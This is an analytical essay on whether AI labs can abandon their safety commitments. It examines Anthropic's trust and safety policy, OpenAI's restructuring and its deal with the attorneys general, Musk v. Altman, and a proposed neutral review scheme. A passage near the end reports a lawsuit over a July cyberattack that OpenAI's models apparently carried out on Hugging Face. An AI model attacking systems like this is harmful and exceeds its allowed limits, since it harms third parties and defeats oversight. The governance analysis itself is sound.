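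Some safeguards discourage a convenient choice of words. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in the report, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The trustees also see the report soon after the executives approve it, and at least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. Any of them could object that the report should have gone to the trustees first, though perhaps only after the model was in use.

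The clause does not seem to have been tested publicly. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that, in his opinion, Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, which suggests that the first Risk Report did not need the trustees' approval. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic considered marginal as well as absolute risk in the August report. That would have triggered the clause only if the comparison had also played a major role in Anthropic's decision.

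### What outside reviewers can examine

Version 3.0 required Anthropic only to consult the board and the trustees when it chose external reviewers for a Risk Report. Under version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the trustees must approve the reviewers and can request an external review at any time, and Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly.

These powers now let a trustee who doubts the company's account get an expert opinion without persuading the executives that the policy requires one. The rule against conflicts of interest also excludes reviewers with close personal relationships at Anthropic, and the company asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. However, a review requested by the trustees may be private. The trustees had not used this power for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought they should use it for at least the next one.

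Without a request, external review is compulsory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must be dramatically accelerating AI progress. In July, Anthropic used version 3.4 to settle a doubtful case in its own favor. It will not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic argued that only an actual increase in the overall pace suggests that progress may run away. The argument is reasonable, but the amendment shows that Anthropic can also use the ordinary amendment procedure to change when outsiders must look at the evidence.

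Anthropic has invited review before it was required to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one part of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. This access compares well with what most regulators got from the companies in the earlier cases. METR helped design these policies, so it is not a complete outsider, but that role gives it no obvious reason to favor Anthropic's decision to abandon the original approach.

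All these powers concern Risk Reports. The policy does not let the trustees order an external review of a proposed amendment. A reviewer who finds that a report describes the risks accurately has not decided whether Anthropic should still be required to pause because of them.

### How independent the trustees are

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The law allows them to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not make them answer to the public. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) partly to fill that gap. The trust holds a special class of shares that earn no money but let it elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow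 over time.

Of everyone involved in Anthropic's decision, the trustees have the least personal stake in it. They have no financial interest in the company, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Some are prominent enough to risk little by disagreeing with the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined the trust. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, is also a trustee. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

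The trustees' strongest power over a policy change is indirect, because they can replace directors who approve one against their advice. But in October 2026 they had not filled all their board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust, and one of those four was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the directors had split along those lines over a change to the safety policy, Dario Amodei would have cast the deciding vote, though as chief executive he also proposes such changes. The directors may have been divided differently in February, and those elected by the trust need not vote together.

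Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public would formally preserve the trust's position. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Ordinary investors would therefore have little power to force Anthropic to weaken its safety policies or to stop the founders from doing so.

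The shareholders may still be able to change the trust itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company said it included them because the trust was an experiment that might need correcting, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might overrule the trustees. According to loops, the trust agreement was still not public in October 2026. The company's certificate of incorporation has no provision for overriding the trust, so any such provision must be in that agreement.

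The founders' new share makes these hidden terms more important. If its votes count towards the supermajority, nobody can weaken the trust without the founders, though the founders would also need other shareholders to join them. If the votes do not count, outside investors might be able to act against the founders' wishes. The front page of the filing does not show whether they count.

Another weakness is who can enforce the trust. According to the Harvard forum's account, the trust agreement lets the company and certain groups of long-term stockholders do so. A charity's trustees answer to an attorney general who represents the public, but the LTBT's trustees would face lawsuits mainly from the people they are supposed to restrain. If the trustees failed to object to a broken promise, the people it was meant to protect would have no obvious way to make them object.

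### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards for a model or halt the model's release. Agreements with two attorneys general preserved this power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over an ordinary release.

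Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, has testified about two delays it formally requested. His testimony is better evidence than a written power alone, because it shows that the committee has been willing to slow the company down. But two requests are too few to show how strict the committee is. It might make very few requests because its staff and colleagues fix problems before a formal vote, or because it rarely looks closely.

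The committee is less independent of the company than its place in the nonprofit suggests. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but at the time of the restructuring the committee's other members did. Those members have to consider the company's commercial interests, but they may also have to delay a product that serves those interests. Critics also doubt whether the committee has enough staff. Without its own experts, it would depend on OpenAI's employees for much of the evidence about whether a model is ready.

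| | Anthropic's LTBT | OpenAI's SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Directors of the controlling nonprofit |
| Power over models | Must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Power over safety policies | Anthropic's board must consult it | Receives material updates to one of OpenAI's two frameworks "for oversight" |
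| Power over the company's board | Can elect and remove a majority of directors | None of its own |

When the committee decides whether to release a model, it asks whether the model is safe enough with its current safeguards. To rule on a claim of changed circumstances, it would instead have to ask whether OpenAI still owes what it promised, whether events have really altered the reasons for the promise, and whether a smaller change to the promise would be enough. The committee could reasonably approve a harmless model while refusing to let OpenAI drop a safeguard for dangerous ones.

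The two decisions can also affect each other. If OpenAI invoked its adjustment clause after a rival's careless release, the committee could still block the next model. But if the chief executive had already amended the Preparedness Framework to remove the promise to halt development at the Critical level, the committee could no longer cite that promise and would have to justify any delay by its own view of the danger.

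## OpenAI's nonprofit promise before attorneys general and courts

Google and Anthropic dropped their pledges without having to persuade anyone outside their companies. OpenAI began as a charity, so when it changed its structure it had to deal with two attorneys general and later a federal judge. The attorneys general negotiated a compromise and published no finding on whether circumstances had changed enough to justify it. The judge accepted a jury's finding that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued too late. She never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

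### OpenAI's account of what changed

OpenAI's lawyers made its case in their letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They knew this would take a lot of money, but thought they could raise it through donations. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the cost of computing then grew far beyond what donors could pay. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meanwhile, companies with no charitable purpose were spending billions of dollars on the same research.

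In March 2019 OpenAI responded by creating a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. By 2025, the lawyers wrote, the same pressures had grown. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google planned to spend $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares.

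The rise in costs is the most convincing part of this account, and it came early. The founders had decided by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so their original plan lasted only about two years. A judge might ask whether they should have foreseen the problem, but few people in 2015 predicted how much computing power AI would need.

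The case for the later restructuring is weaker, because OpenAI helped create the pressure it described. It had accepted recent investments that its lawyers told Bonta were "conditioned on near-term structure changes", and then cited those conditions as a reason to change. The European Medicines Agency made a similar argument about the cost of its second headquarters, and the judge called it self-induced. OpenAI could reply that nobody had offered it better terms, but a court would have needed evidence to assess that claim.

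Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have judged its stronger claim, from 2019. The lawyers wrote that OpenAI announced the new subsidiary publicly and reported it to Bonta's office, citing an annual filing from November 2020, about 20 months after the announcement. They mentioned no approval by that office or by a court.

### Whether the structure was part of the promise

In the letter, the lawyers mainly argued that OpenAI did not need a release because it had kept its promise. They said that its mission had not changed and that the nonprofit would still control the business. They called the plan a "continuation and evolution" of the existing organization.

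They also denied that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use property only for the charitable purpose for which someone gave it. The nonprofit had transferred some assets to the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 but, according to an independent valuation, had received a stake of equal value in return. That stake was now its main charitable asset, and nobody had diverted it to private use. Employees and investors had profited, but the lawyers argued that this served the mission by attracting the talent and money it needed.

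This defense treats the nonprofit structure as a means and the mission as the end. Trustees need a court's permission to change even the means if the donor fixed them in the gift. But OpenAI is a nonprofit corporation, and directors of nonprofit corporations usually have more freedom to decide how to pursue the purpose stated in the certificate of incorporation, the corporation's founding document. The defense therefore depends largely on whether nonprofit control was an arrangement the board could revise or part of what OpenAI had promised to donors, employees and the public.

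The lawyers themselves supplied some evidence for the second view. To show that the 2019 structure was sound, they quoted former employees who had described it as "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. But if people joined OpenAI because the nonprofit was in charge, they relied on the structure as well as the mission.

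The claim that the mission never changed is true only in a narrow sense. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI reworded the mission repeatedly and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. A mission summary in a routine filing lacks the legal force of the certificate of incorporation, to which the attorneys general tied their agreements, but donors and journalists are more likely to read the summary.

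### What the critics asked for

The nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 asked him, according to OpenAI's lawyers, to block the restructuring, establish a proper value for the nonprofit's assets, and distribute those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI. The last request resembles the outcome for the Buck Trust in Marin County, where the court moved the money to a new foundation.

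The lawyers answered that the petition attacked a plan OpenAI had since abandoned. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", leaving the nonprofit to pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. A PBC's board decides for itself how to weigh the public's interests against shareholders', as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* explains. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

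Musk also applied to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025. It could still act on its own, but no outsider could force it to.

OpenAI also held back one of its legal arguments. It incorporated in Delaware, and the petition had raised questions about which state's law applied and how far California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could intervene. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that there was no point in addressing these questions while the two sides were cooperating. Bonta had a practical reason to negotiate, because if he had sued, he might have had to spend months establishing his authority before a judge considered the restructuring.

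### What the two attorneys general did

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, when she learned from the news that OpenAI planned to convert. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her office takes OpenAI's beneficiaries to be all of humanity. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction. The Delaware Department of Justice says she focused on keeping the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, preserving the nonprofit's control, and ensuring that the nonprofit was treated fairly in money and access to technology.

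California's review lasted about a year and a half and covered both the original plan and the revised one. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes "extensive negotiations" that won concessions on charitable assets, safety and OpenAI's presence in the state. OpenAI gave formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October, and Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day.

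Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier structure and with OpenAI's first proposal. The main differences are these:

| | Structure from 2019 | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
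| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Profits above the investors' cap | Go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap, but the nonprofit owns 26% of the company and may receive more shares |
| Charter pledge to help a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

OpenAI therefore obtained a partial release. It could now offer investors ordinary shares without a cap on their returns, but it had to keep the nonprofit in charge of appointing the company's directors. OpenAI accepted this deal and completed the restructuring, which suggests that it had not needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise money. The deal the attorneys general negotiated was closer than OpenAI's first plan to the "suitably tailored" change that *Rufo*, the Boston jail case, requires.

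But the parties to a bargain do not have to explain why a particular promise should end. Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's memorandum discusses whether donations had become inadequate, or whether higher costs justified removing the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. A judge deciding OpenAI's claim would have had to address both questions. The officials may have examined them carefully in private, but the public cannot tell which parts of OpenAI's argument persuaded the officials. Not For Private Gain welcomed the improvements over the first proposal but still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

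### What California relied on

In a signed memorandum, the California Attorney General (2025) conditionally agrees not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. His agreement in paragraph 22 is "based on the Information and documents provided by OpenAI", including its assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. In paragraph 28 he says he knows of no contrary facts and is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI has told him. He reserves all his rights.

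A court that rules on a claim normally tests the evidence and states which facts it accepts. Bonta's office had investigated for far longer than most trials last and may have tested a great deal, but it did not vouch for OpenAI's facts. This protects the public if OpenAI misled the office, because the office's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having left out nothing material. However, it does little to establish whether OpenAI's account was true. Delaware's review was stronger in this respect because Jennings had paid her own financial adviser.

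The attorney general's promise contains a changed-circumstances condition. It holds only if no "material change" occurs in OpenAI's business that would require OpenAI to update its information. The condition probably mattered mostly in the short time before the deal closed. The paragraph does not let either side decide what is material, so a disagreement would presumably have gone to court.

The memorandum also shows that the officials were bargaining over matters a neutral judge would have ignored. Its preamble lists OpenAI's contribution to California's economy, including thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic impact. OpenAI promises to keep both headquarters in the state. Those benefits have no bearing on whether the cost of computing released a charity from its promises, though an attorney general may reasonably want them for Californians.

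OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties, the legal duties that directors owe to the organization. Britain's Takeover Panel does not allow companies to include a fiduciary-duty exception in post-offer undertakings. If OpenAI wanted to leave California, its directors could argue that their duties required it, and Bonta would have to persuade a judge that they were wrong.

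### What OpenAI can no longer end alone

The memorandum did not resolve anything about OpenAI's past promises, but in it OpenAI made new ones to the attorney general. The two can end the agreement only if both consent in writing (paragraph 27), and the Superior Court in San Francisco resolves any dispute about it (paragraph 24). If OpenAI claimed in 2028 that competition had made one of these duties obsolete, it could ask the attorney general for a release. If he refused and OpenAI stopped complying, he could take the dispute to a judge with no stake in the company.

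This differs greatly from the voluntary safety policies that AI labs amend themselves. But the memorandum treats some changes very differently from others, as the table shows.

| What OpenAI wants to do | What the memorandum requires first |
|---|---|
| Transfer control of the company | The nonprofit's consent and 21 days' notice to the attorney general |
| Change the company's legal mission | The nonprofit's consent and 21 days' notice |
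| Remove the nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors | The nonprofit's consent and 21 days' notice |
| Move either headquarters out of California | 21 days' notice |
| Materially change the authority of the Safety and Security Committee | Advance notice, with no set period |
| Change the company's governance guidelines | The nonprofit's consent |
| Revise the OpenAI Charter | No specific procedure |
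| End the memorandum | The attorney general's written consent |

The 21-day notice gives the attorney general a chance to object but not a veto. If he thinks a proposed change is unlawful, he has to persuade OpenAI to withdraw it or go to court before the nonprofit consents. Three weeks is very short for a transaction worth billions of dollars. An American charity that wants to release a restriction on a small, old fund usually has to wait 60 days.

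Paragraph 20 makes the deadline less of a problem. A notice does not count as filed until it includes all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot start the deadline period with a vague letter. The attorney general can request more information, hire experts to review the transaction, and recover reasonable costs from the nonprofit. The nonprofit pays for the experts but does not choose them, which avoids the weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits. However, the attorney general can recover costs only for transactions on the notice list. If OpenAI changed how it interpreted one of its other commitments, the attorney general's office would have to pay for its own advice.

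The nonprofit's consent is also less independent than the table may suggest. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review marking the deal's first anniversary, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also served on the company's board, so most of the people who decide on the company's requests have also helped to run it. The two exceptions were Zico Kolter, whose safety committee had formally delayed two models, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose appointment on 9 September 2026 came about six weeks before the memorandum's one-year deadline.

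Another weakness is that paragraph 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide to give up the Class N shares, through which the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would retain control "so long as" it holds these shares, so the board could end the most important promise in the agreement without ending the agreement itself. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get his 21 days' notice and could argue that the directors were betraying the mission. But he would have to initiate that challenge, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to show that circumstances have changed.

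The attorney general could also release OpenAI from its commitments too easily. The memorandum does not require a hearing, a public consultation or published reasons before the two parties agree to end it. The critics who petitioned Bonta in 2025 would have no vote and might learn of the decision only after he signed it.

### The pledge to help a safer rival

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. Keeping the promise might mean abandoning products worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

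The two attorneys general protected the Charter in different words. California's memorandum says that the company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's list of commitments refers more directly to the company using those principles. According to Not For Private Gain, an attorney in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The coalition also pointed out that the pledge is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, which would bind the company more firmly.

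Suppose that in 2027 a rival with a good safety record announces that it expects to build AGI within a year. OpenAI's directors do not want to honor the Charter's pledge to stop competing with such a project. They say that OpenAI imagined one careful project pulling ahead when it wrote the pledge, and that the pledge no longer makes sense now that several well-funded companies are competing. They delete it from the Charter.

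OpenAI could delete the pledge, which is meant to prevent a dangerous race, without giving 21 days' notice, because the notice list does not include the Charter. The "PBC Delaware charter" on the list is the certificate of incorporation, a different document. By contrast, OpenAI would have to formally notify California before moving its headquarters to Texas.

The attorney general could still sue, but the outcome would depend partly on the meaning of "as published at" in the memorandum, which requires the company to publish the Charter "as published at" a particular web address. If the phrase refers to the text posted there in October 2025, deleting the pledge would break the agreement, but if it refers to whatever OpenAI posts there, the company could rewrite the Charter freely. The first reading is more sensible, since Delaware's office would hardly have valued a concession that OpenAI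 could edit the next day. The drafters could have avoided the argument by attaching a copy of the Charter or adding it to the notice list.

OpenAI could avoid the pledge more easily by leaving it in place and deciding that the rival did not qualify, either because it was not close enough to AGI or because its values were not aligned. The Charter names nobody else to decide whether a rival qualifies, so in practice the pledge works much like a promise with a self-judging clause. A judge might reject a dishonest decision, but would probably hesitate to rule on how close a laboratory was to AGI.

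These questions may soon matter in practice. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If AGI is that close, a rival could be close to it too.

OpenAI published another statement of its values, "Our Principles", in April 2026. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said that these five principles, beginning with democratization, guide its work. The new document did not formally replace the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in September with the pledge intact, but Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how the company now regarded the Charter. A company with two statements of principles can follow the more convenient one without repealing the other. OpenAI similarly has two frameworks for managing dangerous models.

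OpenAI could clear this up in the annual report that the memorandum requires, but it had not published its first one by early September 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say whether it remained committed to the pledge and what it had done to prepare. But paragraph 17 requires only that the company show "progress toward its mission", and OpenAI could satisfy it with a report that never mentions the pledge.

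### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit offered the best chance of a ruling on OpenAI's original promise. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself in federal court in California. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit venture into a commercial one, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach through its investments.

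Musk asked the court for remedies that would have gone beyond anything the attorneys general negotiated. He wanted it to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company.

OpenAI disputed that there was any promise to enforce. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's money had come with no strings attached, so he did not "have a charitable trust to enforce". Its lawyers also said that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm and objected only after his co-founders refused to let him control it. If the jury had believed this, it might have decided that Musk had agreed to the change, or that nonprofit control was never a condition of his gifts.

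The deciding issue was whether Musk sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year time limit, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk filed on 5 August 2024, so he was too late if the three years began before 5 August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that it created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps.

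OpenAI twice asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to throw out Musk's claims as filed too late, first based on his written allegations and later on the evidence both sides had gathered before trial. She refused both times and left a jury to resolve the two sides' dispute over what had happened and when.

The trial lasted three weeks. Jurors heard about OpenAI's founding, Altman's brief removal in 2023, and a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. On 18 May 2026 all nine jurors agreed, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the finding at once and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. The court dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026,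 *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

The jurors heard weeks of evidence about OpenAI's mission, but the first question on the verdict form was about timing. Because of their answer, they did not have to decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether rising costs excused what it did. The judge had planned to settle remedies separately, and a witness was already testifying about them when the clerk announced that the jury had a verdict.

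OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo replied that the jury had made no finding on breach of charitable trust. Molo was right. The jurors decided when Musk had learned enough to sue, and that decision shows almost nothing about what OpenAI owed. But Savitt had a fair point that timing was a disputed question of fact, and Musk lost on it after a full hearing.

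Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings when there is good evidence for them. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promise.

### How time limits affect a gradual change

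Time limits on lawsuits are especially awkward when an organization moves away from a promise in stages. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company but kept it under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. If a donor had sued then, OpenAI would have answered that the mission still governed the company, and the donor might well have lost. If the donor instead waited until the caps were removed, OpenAI could argue that the time limit had started running in 2019. Donors are therefore safest suing at the first doubtful step, even though the evidence of a breach is weakest then and the organization has done the least harm.

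There are also good reasons for a time limit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, and employees had built careers there. If a donor could challenge the 2019 structure at any time, neither Microsoft nor the employees could rely on it. Old disputes are also harder to judge fairly, and this trial already depended on what people had written and said almost ten years earlier.

A court could protect both sides by treating each major step as a separate decision with its own time limit for suing. A donor who accepted the capped structure in 2019 could still object to losing the caps later. Musk made a similar argument about 2023, but he had to persuade the jury that the real breach came with Microsoft's money. OpenAI could have disputed that the caps had ended at all, since its lawyers wrote in May 2025 that the "Capped-Profit Enterprise remains in place today". No court has had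 to decide when the caps ended or whether removing them needed a new justification.

The problem would be smaller if OpenAI had needed a judge's permission first, as charity trustees do, because a donor's delay would not have decided the case.

### Who else may sue

Most people who care about OpenAI's promise could not have sued to enforce it, however early they filed. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But enforcing a charity's purpose is the attorney general's job, and members of the public usually have no standing to do it. Musk got his case to trial because he had given a large sum and argued that it came with conditions.

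Musk was also a competitor, having launched xAI about a year and a half before he sued, and OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Whether OpenAI kept its promise does not depend on his motive, but his motive does show a weakness of leaving enforcement to private donors, since few can afford a case like this without expecting to gain from it. A competitor might also drop a strong claim in exchange for a settlement that benefits itself more than the charity.

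In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other companies in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported. Their claim did not depend on having given money to OpenAI, but a private plaintiff under that law generally has to show that it has lost money or property. This is a serious obstacle for people whose main complaint is that a company may harm them in the future.

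The attorney general does not face that obstacle. On 16 November, four days after the nonprofits sued, Bonta brought his own case against the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same unfair competition law and on public nuisance law. It concerns the July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face and accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices.

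This suit could hold OpenAI to some of its public assurances without proof that a donor created a trust. A court would have to decide whether the assurances were misleading and whether the company endangered the public, but not whether the cost of computing justified the restructuring.

The complaint also raises doubts about how well an attorney general can judge a claim when the company holds the evidence. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to do so. If Bonta's description is accurate, even an official with subpoena power may struggle to get the facts from OpenAI. A year earlier, his office had relied on information from OpenAI when it agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

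## What neutral review of an AI lab's claim could look like

An AI lab that wanted a neutral judge of its changed-circumstances claims could write a review procedure into its own promises, without waiting for a new law. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. A similar body could also decide whether a lab may drop a promise.

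### Which promises to cover, and who may object

A review procedure should cover only the promises that a lab marks in advance as reviewable, such as a commitment to pause, to keep a particular safeguard or to let outsiders test a model before release. Reviewing every edit to a safety policy would waste time on minor changes. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, partly on matters such as how recent the information in a risk report must be.

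A lab could escape review by marking none of its promises. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei has defended ending Anthropic's pause pledge as necessary for flexibility, and other chief executives may well feel the same about their own policies. Labs would still be free to promise less, just as British takeover rules let a bidder state an intention instead of giving an undertaking, but marking would show readers which promises a lab can drop on its own. If a promise is too important to depend on a lab's choice, legislators can make it a legal duty. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government.

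A lab's public pledge isn't made to anyone in particular, so the procedure has to say who can object. Anyone should be able to send evidence, but the right to a written answer could belong to a shorter list, such as the lab's trustees or safety committee, any group of 20 employees, and the state attorney general. Rivals may have the best information, but they gain if the lab keeps pausing, so they are better suited to giving evidence than to having a right to an answer. The review should go ahead even if nobody objects, because silence doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Nobody answered the last consultation about *The Times*, for example, but some readers may still have disagreed.

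### Who decides and who pays

The obvious danger is that reviewers come to serve the lab's interests. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate developers of the most advanced models, would bar a lab and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and would prohibit tying the auditor's pay to its findings. But the lab would still choose its auditor each year. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address part of this problem by excluding teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, and by requiring Anthropic's trustees to approve the choice.

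A stronger design would borrow from the Gujarat audit trial. Each lab would pay a flat yearly fee into a common fund, and the fund's administrator would draw three reviewers at random from a standing list whenever a lab made a claim. If the three reviewers and five staff each worked for ten weeks at $15,000 a week, the review would cost $1.2 million, very little for a company that spends billions on computing. Keeping the list long enough for a random draw to make much difference would be harder than funding the review.

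### Evidence, secrets and rivals

The lab should give reviewers its reasons for both making the promise and abandoning it. Board papers from when it made the promise can show whether it expected the change in circumstances, but the lab is unlikely to volunteer them. Reviewers also need to see its forecasts about competitors and any smaller changes to the promise that it considered.

Secrecy, which labs will raise as an objection to sharing these files, is mainly a reason to limit what reviewers publish. The House bill would give auditors unredacted records but let a lab restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises. Licensed verifiers, who would assess the largest labs, would have to report any material limit on what they could see. A review procedure could also require reviewers to treat a point as unproved if the lab withholds the evidence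 for it.

Claims about competitors are harder to check because the lab often doesn't know the facts itself. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether its own competitor-based commitments apply. Labs can't safely solve this by telling each other when they plan to train or pause, because such exchanges could look like an agreement to limit output, which American antitrust law treats harshly.

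A reviewer could instead question each rival separately and publish only a conclusion, for example that at least one other developer has passed a threshold without comparable safeguards. If a rival refused to answer, the reviewer would have to rely on public documents and tests of released models. Labs that wanted to promise to pause together could first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge their plan.

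### The burden, the standard and the wait

The lab should bear the burden of proof, because it wants the change and holds most of the evidence. Reviewers should decide for themselves whether conditions have changed but give the lab more leeway in choosing how to respond, much as judges do under *Rufo*.

Reviewers should not have to decide whether the promise was wise. Holden Karnofsky thought Anthropic's pause pledge had been a mistake from the start, and a lab that thinks this about its own promise should be able to say so. The procedure could treat such regret as a separate ground for release with a longer notice period, so that a lab gains nothing by presenting it as a change in circumstances.

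The promise should stay binding during the review. A lab can avoid much of the delay by giving notice early, though labs will object that the field moves too fast to wait. With early notice, a twelve-week review would have added little to the year or so that Anthropic spent rewriting its policy.

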